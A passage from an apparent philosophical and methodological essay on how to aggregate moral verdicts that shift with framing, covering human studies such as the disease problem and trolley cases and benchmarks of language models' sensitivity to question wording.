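Suppose the researcher is nevertheless willing to guess how large each framing's bias tends to be. If the biases are independent and average zero, the weights that minimise the expected squared error are proportional to 1/σ_f², where σ_f is the standard deviation of framing f's bias. If she thinks σ is 10 points for the lives-saved wording and 20 points for the lives-lost wording, the weights are 80% and 20%, and the average is 62%. If she thinks the reverse, the average is 32%. The best weights also depend on how the biases are related. If the two biases always have opposite signs and one is always exactly twice as large as the other, the best weights are proportional to 1/σ_f, and the 62% becomes 55%. She has to base her guesses about the biases on something other than the shares.

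### How often framing decides the answer

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether framing effects make moral intuitions untrustworthy in general. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that they do, as an objection to moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. He held that people's intuitions are unreliable in circumstances where they are subject to framing effects, so people need independent confirmation to be justified in trusting them. He declined to set an exact cut-off for reliability, but thought a belief isn't justified if it is reasonable to give it a 45% chance of being false.

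Demaree-Cotton accepts that standard for the sake of argument but objects that he never measured the chance of error. A framing effect doesn't show that framing is likely to have decided any particular person's answer. She imagines an action that 90% of people rate as right under frame A and 20% under frame B. From that 70-point gap, she puts the chance that a random participant would have answered differently under the other frame at 70%, which is clearly too high. The gaps in real experiments are much smaller. Across the significant framing effects she collected, about 80% of participants on average would have given the same answer under the other frame, and the figure was below 70% for only four of 30 effects. She is inclined to think that 80% is enough for an initial justification that later evidence could overturn.

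However, the 80% is the most favourable reading of these experiments. When each person sees only one frame, the gap between the shares is the smallest proportion of people who could have switched, because some people may switch in opposite directions and cancel out. With shares of 90% and 20%, between 70% and 90% of people could have switched. With shares of 60% and 40%, the range is 20% to 100%.

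Demaree-Cotton also considers the worry that several frames may affect a judgment at once outside the laboratory. If each has an independent 20% chance of changing the answer, the chance that none does is 64% with two frames and 51% with three. She replies that nobody had studied how such frames combine, so the worry remains unresolved.

Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, grants that Demaree-Cotton's 80% figure rules out one kind of self-doubt, but finds it less reassuring than she does because he expects framing to be only one of many irrelevant influences. He also warns against confusing consistency with reliability, since someone can give the same wrong answer every time. In the model, the 80% figure concerns differences between the biases and gives no information about v.

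Andow's main objection is that framing can change how strongly people hold a view even when it doesn't change the view. In Wiegmann and colleagues' trapdoor case, the average rating on the six-point scale was 3.24 in one order and 2.12 in the other. Both averages are against acting, but the second is much firmer. Andow gives the example of John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits without legal entitlement and that the state should help people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and Jane about the second, so they will probably end up with different views of a just benefits system. He suggests that philosophers use only the direction of their intuitions and ignore the strength, though he doubts they can fully manage it. The averaged verdict V(w) follows this advice when it uses yes-or-no shares. A researcher who averages ratings doesn't follow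 it, and her weights can change how firm a verdict looks without changing the majority.

### The error rate depends on the weights

Demaree-Cotton's 70% is the same whichever frame people happen to see. The chance of error is not. Suppose that in her example the action really is right, which is the majority's answer under frame A. Then 10% of people are wrong under frame A and 80% under frame B. If frame A has weight w, the overall error rate is

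0.80 − 0.70 · w

If the action is really right, the error rate is 1 − V(w), because everyone who doesn't call it right is mistaken. If the action is really wrong, the error rate is V(w).

| Weight on frame A | Error if the action is right | Error if the action is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% |
| 80% | 24% | 76% |
| 100% | 10% | 90% |

With equal weights, the error rate if the action is right is 45%, which Sinnott-Armstrong thought too high. If people meet frame A four times out of five, it is 24%. So whether the same people, with the same dispositions, pass his test depends on how often they meet each frame. A researcher therefore can't set the weights by first measuring how reliable people's judgments are, because she needs the weights and the right answer to calculate that reliability.

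### People whose answers don't change

Demaree-Cotton mentions in an aside that the chance of a framing having decided someone's answer depends on the answer. Of 100 people, 90 call the action right under frame A. If all switchers follow the frame, 70 of those 90 would have called it wrong under frame B. The ten who call it wrong under frame A would have done so under frame B too, since they called it wrong even under the frame that favours "right".

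Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, turn this observation into a method for economic choices. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out both go against the default. If their choices reflect what they want under either policy, then 75% of customers choose consistently, and 40/75, or 53%, of those prefer to share their data.

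The same calculation works for the disease problem if everyone who switches follows the framing. Then 22% of people always choose the certain programme, 28% never do, and the remaining 50% switch. Among the stable half, 22/50, or 44%, choose the certain programme. In general, if p_1 is the larger share and p_2 the smaller, the stable group's share is

s = p_2 / (p_2 + 1 − p_1)

This is equivalent to weighting the framings, although it appears to avoid doing so. Setting V(w) equal to 44% gives 0.22 + 0.50 · w = 0.44, so w is 0.44. The weight on the framing with the larger share always equals s, because switchers choose the certain programme whenever they read the lives-saved wording. The average therefore counts a proportion w of switchers as choosing that programme, and it matches the stable group's share only if that proportion is also s.

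The weight on a wording therefore depends on who answers. In the trolley case, 65% of undergraduates answered "permissible" to the "you" wording and 90% to the "John" wording. The stable group's share is 65/75, or 87%, so "John" gets 87% of the weight. Among philosophers, the shares were 89% for "you" and 64% for "John", and "John" gets only 15% of the weight. Anyone who thinks one wording measures moral views better than the other will find this odd.

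The method also never changes the majority when there are two framings. A little algebra gives

s − 50% = (equal-weight average − 50%) / (1 − gap)

where the gap is p_1 − p_2. The stable group is always on the same side of 50% as the equally weighted average, but further from it. This can still affect other thresholds. With shares of 80% and 50%, the average is 65% and the stable share is 71%, which would satisfy a two-thirds rule. Goldin and Reck make the same point about referendums. If officials split two question wordings evenly among voters, they pull the result towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority.

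The stable group is harder to identify for language models. A researcher can draw a hundred answers under each wording, but no answer under one wording comes from the same respondent as an answer under another.

### What the method assumes

Goldin and Reck state four assumptions. The framing must be irrelevant to what people prefer. The assignment of people to framings must be unrelated to how they would answer, which randomising ensures. The stable answers must be the right ones for the people who give them. This third assumption fails if people make the same mistake under every framing, as in the row of the table where v is 85%. Nobody may respond to a framing in the opposite direction from everyone else.

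If the last assumption fails, the calculation wrongly counts people who go against the framing as stable and splits them evenly between the two answers, which pulls s towards 50%. The true s for the stable group in the disease problem would then be 44% or lower, possibly zero.

Even if all four hold, 44% describes only the stable half of the participants. To apply it to everyone, the researcher must assume that switchers would split the same way if framing didn't affect them. Otherwise, she knows only that v is between 22% and 72%. If she also drops the assumption about direction, v could be anywhere from 0% to 94%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people may then prefer one answer even though a majority gives the other under every framing.

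Stable people could differ from switchers in many ways. Someone who has a firm principle, or cares a lot about the outcome, may think past the wording. In Goldin and Reck's own data on pension plans, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol. The last study in *Moral preference reversals* found that people whose moral judgments reversed between elicitation methods tended to score higher on Faith in Intuition, a measure of trust in gut feelings. So intuitive thinkers are probably under-represented among stable people.

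A researcher can correct for differences she can observe. Suppose the participants in the disease problem fall into two groups of equal size.

| | Younger people | Older people | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain programme, lives-saved wording | 94% | 50% | 72% |
| Certain programme, lives-lost wording | 14% | 30% | 22% |
| Stable | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Certain programme, among the stable | 70% | 37.5% | 44% |

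The older group supplies four fifths of the stable people, so the 44% mostly reflects their verdicts. If she calculates the share among stable people within each group and then counts the groups equally, she gets 54%, a majority for the certain programme. But this assumes that switchers resemble stable people of the same age, and she could get a different figure by dividing people by education or religion.

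Goldin and Reck's other approach is to change how easily framing sways people without changing what they prefer, for example by making them memorise a long number while they decide. Suppose that 80% choose the certain programme under one wording and 15% under the other when people have this burden, compared with 72% and 22% without it. Removing the burden then adds 7 points to the share who choose the certain programme under both wordings and 8 points to the share who choose it under neither. So about 47% of the people whose choices become stable prefer the certain programme. This gives information about some of the people whom framing can sway, but not about those who follow the wording however much attention they can spare.

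### Asking the same people twice

A more direct way to check for switching is to give the same people both framings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of moral framing. They argue that experiments in which each person sees only one framing can't accurately show how much framing changes moral judgments, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Designs like theirs bear on the assumption about direction, because each person's two answers show whether she switched and which way. But someone who remembers her first answer may repeat it to appear consistent, and would then be wrongly counted as stable.

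People also change their answers when the question is almost identical. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five, then to judge them again six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. The ratings from the two sessions had an average correlation of 0.66. Ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale for 10% of people on Footbridge, 16% on a dilemma called Shark and 20% on one called Gas.

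Some switching between framings is therefore ordinary inconsistency, and part of it will go against the framing. If half of these reversals go each way, roughly 5% to 10% of people would answer against the framing by chance. Removing them from the stable group in the disease problem lowers its share only slightly, from 44% to between 40% and 43%. Chance inconsistency is a bigger problem for the idea that a stable answer reveals a settled view, because a person who answered at random would give the same answer under both framings half the time.

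The paper adds that a change of mind is no cause for concern if it is due to reasons, such as an argument somebody heard during the week. This suggests giving more weight to answers people give after they have had a chance to find reasons.

### Answers given after reflection

Economists sometimes rely on a single situation in which they believe everyone chooses well. If shoppers buy less of a product when the price on the shelf includes the tax, their choices with the tax displayed are the better guide, because they have to pay it either way. This puts all the weight on one framing because it supplies a fact that everyone agrees is relevant. Goldin and Reck doubt that such a situation exists for most defaults and order effects. In the disease problem, a wording that gives both the number saved and the number who die arguably has the same advantage, but only for participants who wouldn't otherwise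 work out one number from the other.

Knowing about framing doesn't seem to protect people from it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that framing effects were no smaller among participants who said they already knew the trolley problem or the disease problem's framing effect, or among those who reported having a stable opinion beforehand. Giving extra weight to participants who called themselves informed or decided would therefore not have reduced the effects.

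Letting people compare their answers works better. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them again under one of three conditions. In the first round, people rated the two cases in a pair differently 62% of the time, counting even single-point differences. The inconsistency score adds up the differences across the five pairs and runs from 0 to 25.

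| Second round | Score before | Score after | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cases shown one at a time again | 5.11 | 3.68 | 38% |
| Cases shown side by side | 5.10 | 2.98 | 52% |
| Side by side, after a prompt to check one's own consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 51% |

Seeing the cases side by side reduced inconsistency significantly more than seeing them separately again. The extra prompt made no significant difference. Openly recognising an inconsistency was neither necessary nor sufficient for reducing it.

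These results are a reason to expect smaller differences between framings after reflection, which would make the choice of weights matter less. They aren't yet a reason to trust the reflective answers more. Someone can become consistent by changing her better judgment to match her worse one, or by settling on a verdict between the two. A drop in the score doesn't show which verdict people moved towards. In the model, it shows that the biases have become more alike, which is compatible with any value of v.

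Showing cases side by side also changes the task, which can affect the verdict. *Moral preference reversals* found that people's moral judgments can fully reverse when researchers ask for them in a different way. A researcher could trust the side-by-side verdict because the differences between the cases are easier to see, or distrust it because the comparison might make a difference, such as the number of lives saved, seem more important than it is. Either way, she is relying on an opinion about how much that difference should count, which is what the participants were supposed to tell her.

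A better justification comes from moral philosophy, where the standard method is reflective equilibrium. A person compares her verdicts on cases with her general principles and adjusts each in light of the other until they fit together. Her final verdicts have a stronger claim to be hers than her first reactions, because she has considered the alternatives and still holds them. A researcher can therefore justify weighting reflective conditions before she knows what verdicts they produce. But an early framing can still affect the verdicts a person reaches through this process. Andow imagines a student whose class on climate change always follows her class on reproductive ethics. If this order weakens her first intuitions about future generations, it could affect which arguments she finds persuasive and even what she later chooses to work on.

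All of this assumes that there is a v to find. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people often have several contradictory intuitions, each of them perfectly stable. *Moral preference reversals* argues that people at least sometimes construct their moral judgments in the moment, depending on the task. On either view, reflection would produce a verdict that the person didn't have before, and the researcher would have to defend it by the quality of the process. Sometimes reflection wouldn't settle on one verdict. Even with the cases side by side, people left 48% of their inconsistent pairs at least partly unresolved, so the researcher would still have two verdicts from the same person to weight and combine.

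## Verdicts that hold under every weighting

A researcher who can't defend one set of weights can still look for verdicts that don't depend on the choice. She gives a verdict only if it holds under every weighting, or under every weighting in a stated set.

### A ranking that no framing contradicts

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, developed this idea for people whose choices change with the framing. Economists usually infer that someone prefers x to y when she takes x although she could have had y. That inference fails if she takes x under one framing and y under another. Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y only if she never chooses y when x is available:

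x P* y if, for every set of options X that contains both and every framing d, her choices from (X, d) do not include y

They call d an ancillary condition, a feature of the setting that may affect her choice but that a planner acting for her would treat as irrelevant. She need not choose x either, since she may prefer a third option to both.

In an example from the 2008 working paper of the same title, a shopper buys strawberry jam when the shop offers only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it offers thirty. Neither "strawberry" nor "nothing" ranks above the other, because he has chosen each when the other was available.

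The relation P* has no cycles, so any finite set of options contains at least one that no other option in the set ranks above. If someone picks an option under even one admitted framing, P* ranks no other option available at the time above it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this second property ranks only pairs that P* also ranks.

They treat a person's choices as a guide to her welfare simply because the choices are hers, and don't claim that consistent choices reveal hidden preferences. The rule therefore suits a researcher who doubts that an undistorted verdict exists. But a shopper has authority over which jam is better for him, whereas somebody who judges a killing permissible can be wrong however consistently she says so. Applied to moral verdicts, the rule identifies the verdicts people hold under every framing, and those may not be right.

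### From one person's choices to verdict shares

For a group, the closest equivalent is to require every verdict share p_f to fall on the same side of 50%. This is the same as requiring V(w) to fall on that side under every weighting, because a weighting can put all the weight on a single dissenting framing.

Among the five train cases that Wiegmann and colleagues tested, Footbridge has a majority verdict that holds however the two tested orders are weighted, because 76% opposed the push in one order and 80% in the other. Nobody tested the other 118 possible orders of the five cases, but one of them would have to lower opposition by more than 25 points to threaten the majority.

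The trapdoor case also passes, with 52% and 80% against acting, but far less securely. The 52% is 13 people out of 25, so one changed answer would have broken the agreement.

Some language models' verdicts pass a small version of the test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five families of models ten moral scenarios, each in two wordings, with and without extended reasoning. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in nine or ten of the scenarios. With so few scenarios, the 95% interval around each agreement rate extends about 20 points either way, and a third wording might have produced more disagreement.

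The group rule is weaker than Bernheim and Rangel's. If 60% of people approve of an act under each of two framings, as few as 20% might approve under both. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, anyone who switches between framings has no ranking. In the disease problem, half the participants would have no ranking if everyone who switches does so in the direction the wording favors.

### How often the rule gives no verdict

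The rule gives no verdict on the disease problem, because the two wordings have majorities for different programmes. Avoiding weights leaves some cases undecided, and adding framings can leave more undecided. Bernheim and Rangel note that admitting more choice situations can only remove rankings from P*.

The Reddit study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva gives an idea of how often language models' verdicts would fail to hold under every weighting. Small edits to a post changed few verdicts, but 41% of the posts had at least one verdict change. In the sample of 1,200 texts, they also asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions into the system message (a separate text that sets up the model's task), or removed the instructions. A model gave the same verdict in all three forms only 35.7% of the time.

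That sample contained more hard cases than ordinary posts do. Starting verdicts that blamed the other party stayed the same under every form of the question 59.5% of the time, compared with roughly 19% for the other verdicts. Since 55.6% of verdicts on the original posts blamed the other party, requiring unanimity would yield a verdict in about 40% of ordinary cases. Some of this disagreement is ordinary inconsistency unrelated to framing.

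A less detailed verdict holds under every weighting more often. Of the changes between forms, 47.6% did not affect whether the narrator bore any blame, so a researcher who needs to know only that can ignore them.

Small samples also produce false disagreement between framings. Suppose 60% of people approve of an act under each of ten framings, and 25 people answer each one. Each group then has a 15% chance of showing no majority for approval, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten groups is 81%. With 200 people per framing, the chance of it happening in at least one group drops to about 2%. A researcher who uses the unanimity rule therefore needs much larger groups than one who averages.

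*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) applied unanimity to questions with known answers in law, medicine and finance. Nine open models answered many versions of each question, some of which suggested a wrong answer. The paper compared their average accuracy with their "strict accuracy", which counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly.

| Question type | Average accuracy | Strict accuracy |
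| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | 52.4% to 61.0% | 0.0% for every model |
| Multiple choice | 48.0% to 60.3% | 1.4% to 35.2% |

The zeros are less serious than they look. Each yes-or-no question had about 60 versions, half of them negated, so a model that always answered "yes" would average about 50%. These models did little better, so there was little knowledge for the framing to disturb. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Phi-4 answered 59.7% of the individual questions correctly and got every version right in 35.2% of the cases, so its correct answers were concentrated in cases where the wording hardly mattered.

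### A range instead of a single average

Most people would reject some weightings outright, such as one that puts all the weight on the lives-lost wording. A researcher can state which weightings she considers admissible and report the lowest and highest averages they produce. If she thinks the lives-saved wording deserves between 25% and 75% of the weight, support for the certain programme runs from

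0.22 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 34.5% to 0.22 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 59.5%

This range includes 50%, so she still has no majority verdict. But she can rule out the two-thirds majority for the certain programme that the 72% alone would have suggested.

The same limits have another description that works for any number of framings. Give part of the weight equally to all the framings and let the rest, a proportion ε, go anywhere. If V₀ is the equally weighted average, then

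lowest V = (1 − ε) · V₀ + ε · (smallest share)

highest V = (1 − ε) · V₀ + ε · (largest share)

With two framings and ε at 50%, each framing gets between 25% and 75% of the weight. The table applies these limits to the five train cases. The last column gives the proportion of the weight that can be divided freely between the framings before the majority against acting might disappear.

| Case | Against acting, any weighting | Against acting, half the weight free | Free weight the majority can withstand |
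| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | 32% to 68% | 41% to 59% | none (a tie) |
| Run Over | 32% to 72% | 42% to 62% | 10% |
| Redirect | 40% to 72% | 48% to 64% | 38% |
| Trap | 52% to 80% | 59% to 73% | all of it |
| Footbridge | 76% to 80% | 77% to 79% | all of it |

Redirect and Run Over both fail the unanimity test, but someone who roughly accepts equal weights has much better grounds for a verdict on Redirect than on Run Over.

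The researcher also has to choose the limits. If she lets the lives-saved wording have between 40% and 55% of the weight, the range is 42% to 49.5% and the gamble wins. If she raises the upper limit to 60%, the top of the range becomes 52% and she has no verdict. It is usually easier to argue that a wording deserves at least a quarter of the weight than that it deserves exactly half. But near a tipping weight she needs a precise limit, which is no easier to justify than a precise weight.

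She could instead build the set from weightings that other people have proposed. Because V(w) is linear in the weights, if several weightings give a majority to the same side, every mixture of them does too. The certain programme gets 47% under equal weights and 27% under the weights of the imagined newspapers, which describe the outcomes as deaths nine times in ten. A reader torn between these two weightings can conclude that the gamble wins without choosing one.

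Alternatively, she can leave the limits to her readers and report only the tipping weight, which is 56% on the lives-saved wording in the disease problem. For the captain and the villagers, it is 91% on the version about "Jim". Many readers will find so high a weight implausible and accept that there is no majority for an obligation to shoot. But readers who like a verdict may find the weights it needs plausible. With more than two framings there is no single tipping weight, so she can report how much free weight it takes to overturn the majority instead. When the US models judged the robbery dilemma in four wordings, the share for robbery was 45.5% on an equally weighted average and 98% in the wording where it was highest, so about 9% free weight is enough to overturn the majority against robbery.

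### The best worst case

Researchers who test language models on tasks with a scoring standard have begun to report the score for the worst wording as well as the average. An early example, *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), tested seven models on eleven wordings of each request and reported their best, worst and average scores. Larger models had better averages but were no more robust. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) also reports scores for the best and worst prompt templates alongside the mean.

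*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far accuracy falls from the original question to the worst altered version, across six multiple-choice tests. The average drop was 2.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.1 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 11.5 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. In most models, typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so a comparison based on one wording can identify the wrong model as best.

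In these tests the worst wording is the one with the fewest correct answers. Moral verdicts have no answer key, and the wording with the least support for one option has the most support for its opposite. A worst-case rule for verdicts therefore has to compare each option's lowest support under any admissible weighting and select the option whose lowest support is highest. In the disease problem, with the lives-saved wording weighted between 25% and 75%, the lowest support is 34.5% for the certain programme and 40.5% for the gamble, so the rule selects the gamble.

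With two options, this rule always favours the side where the midpoint of the range falls. Here the midpoint is 47%, the same as the equally weighted average. If every weighting is admissible, the midpoint is halfway between the smallest and largest shares, so the rule in effect gives half the weight to each of the two most extreme framings and none to the others. Suppose nine wordings have 70% approval and one has 20%. The average is 65%, but the midpoint is 45%, so the verdict is against the act.

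With three options, it can do something stranger. For example, a hospital might have to choose a rule for allocating a scarce drug, and a survey might describe the problem in two ways.

| Rule | Support, first wording | Support, second wording | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Youngest first | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Lottery | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Sickest first | 10% | 55% | 10% |

The lottery has the highest minimum support across the two wordings, though no weighting of them makes it the most popular option. A hospital that wants to avoid imposing a rule that hardly anyone accepts might reasonably choose it anyway, but judging by minimum support would mislead someone who wants to know which rule people favour.

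### Fixing the set of framings

All these rules need a list of framings, and a verdict that holds under every weighting of ten wordings may fail when an eleventh is added. Adding one wording to a long list changes an average only a little, but under the unanimity rule a single wording with a share of 49% is enough to remove the verdict. Anyone allowed to add wordings can therefore block any verdict they dislike, if they can find one wording under which it fails.

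Such wordings are probably unusual. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that the paraphrase on which a model did worst tended to be further from the original question, in the model's internal representation, than paraphrases typically were from each other. A researcher could exclude distant wordings, but a distant wording isn't necessarily a bad one. She could also require a majority under nine framings in ten instead of all of them, but that rule depends on counting wordings, so a few near-copies can again decide the result.

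Bernheim and Rangel accept that some choice situations should be left out, on grounds other than the choice itself. Their main ground is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, if someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, and the room turns out to have been dark, they would disregard that choice. Similarly, the small models in the negation audit may have misread the proposals that contained "not". If a researcher excludes those proposals for this reason, the small models' verdicts are against the acts under both remaining wordings.

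People understand the disease problem whether they read "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will die", so misunderstanding gives no reason to discard either set of choices. Bernheim and Rangel also consider asking people which of their own conflicting choices should count, but the answer would be another choice, made under some framing of its own. It could conflict with a further choice about which choices count, and there is no natural place to stop.

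Verdicts can also agree across framings because all the wordings on a list push people the same way, even if their views aren't settled. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, putting four arbitrary worked examples before the question reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options from 14.3% to 4.3%, without any training. But the model still sided with whoever was telling the story 48.8% of the time, compared with 45.3% without the examples. More of its verdicts would have passed a unanimity test over orders, though its judgment was no more independent.

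### When there is no option to abstain

Bernheim and Rangel advise respecting choices where they give clear guidance and living with the ambiguity elsewhere. An analyst can do that, but the official facing the outbreak has to start one programme or the other, and if the bystander at the lever does nothing, five people die. If the rule for contested cases is to keep the status quo, whoever defines the status quo also decides those cases.

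Some systems can abstain. A chatbot can usefully tell a user that its verdict on his quarrel depends on how he describes it, and a system that sorts complaints can pass the contested ones to a person. But disagreement between wordings may not be the best sign of when to abstain. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested models that judge whether material containing images is unsafe, using 15 prompts for each judgment. Across 14 combinations of model and test, disagreement between the prompts was never the single best of three signals for deciding when to withhold an answer. Averaging the prompts' scores separated safe from unsafe material better than the median prompt did in 13 of the 14 combinations on one measure and in nine on another. These tasks have right answers, so the results show only that averaging conflicting prompts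 can work well when somebody can check the result.

A system that has to answer every time could follow the unanimous verdict where there is one and use a weighted average otherwise. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's everyday disputes, it would need the average in roughly 60% of cases, including most of those in which the model didn't simply blame the other party.
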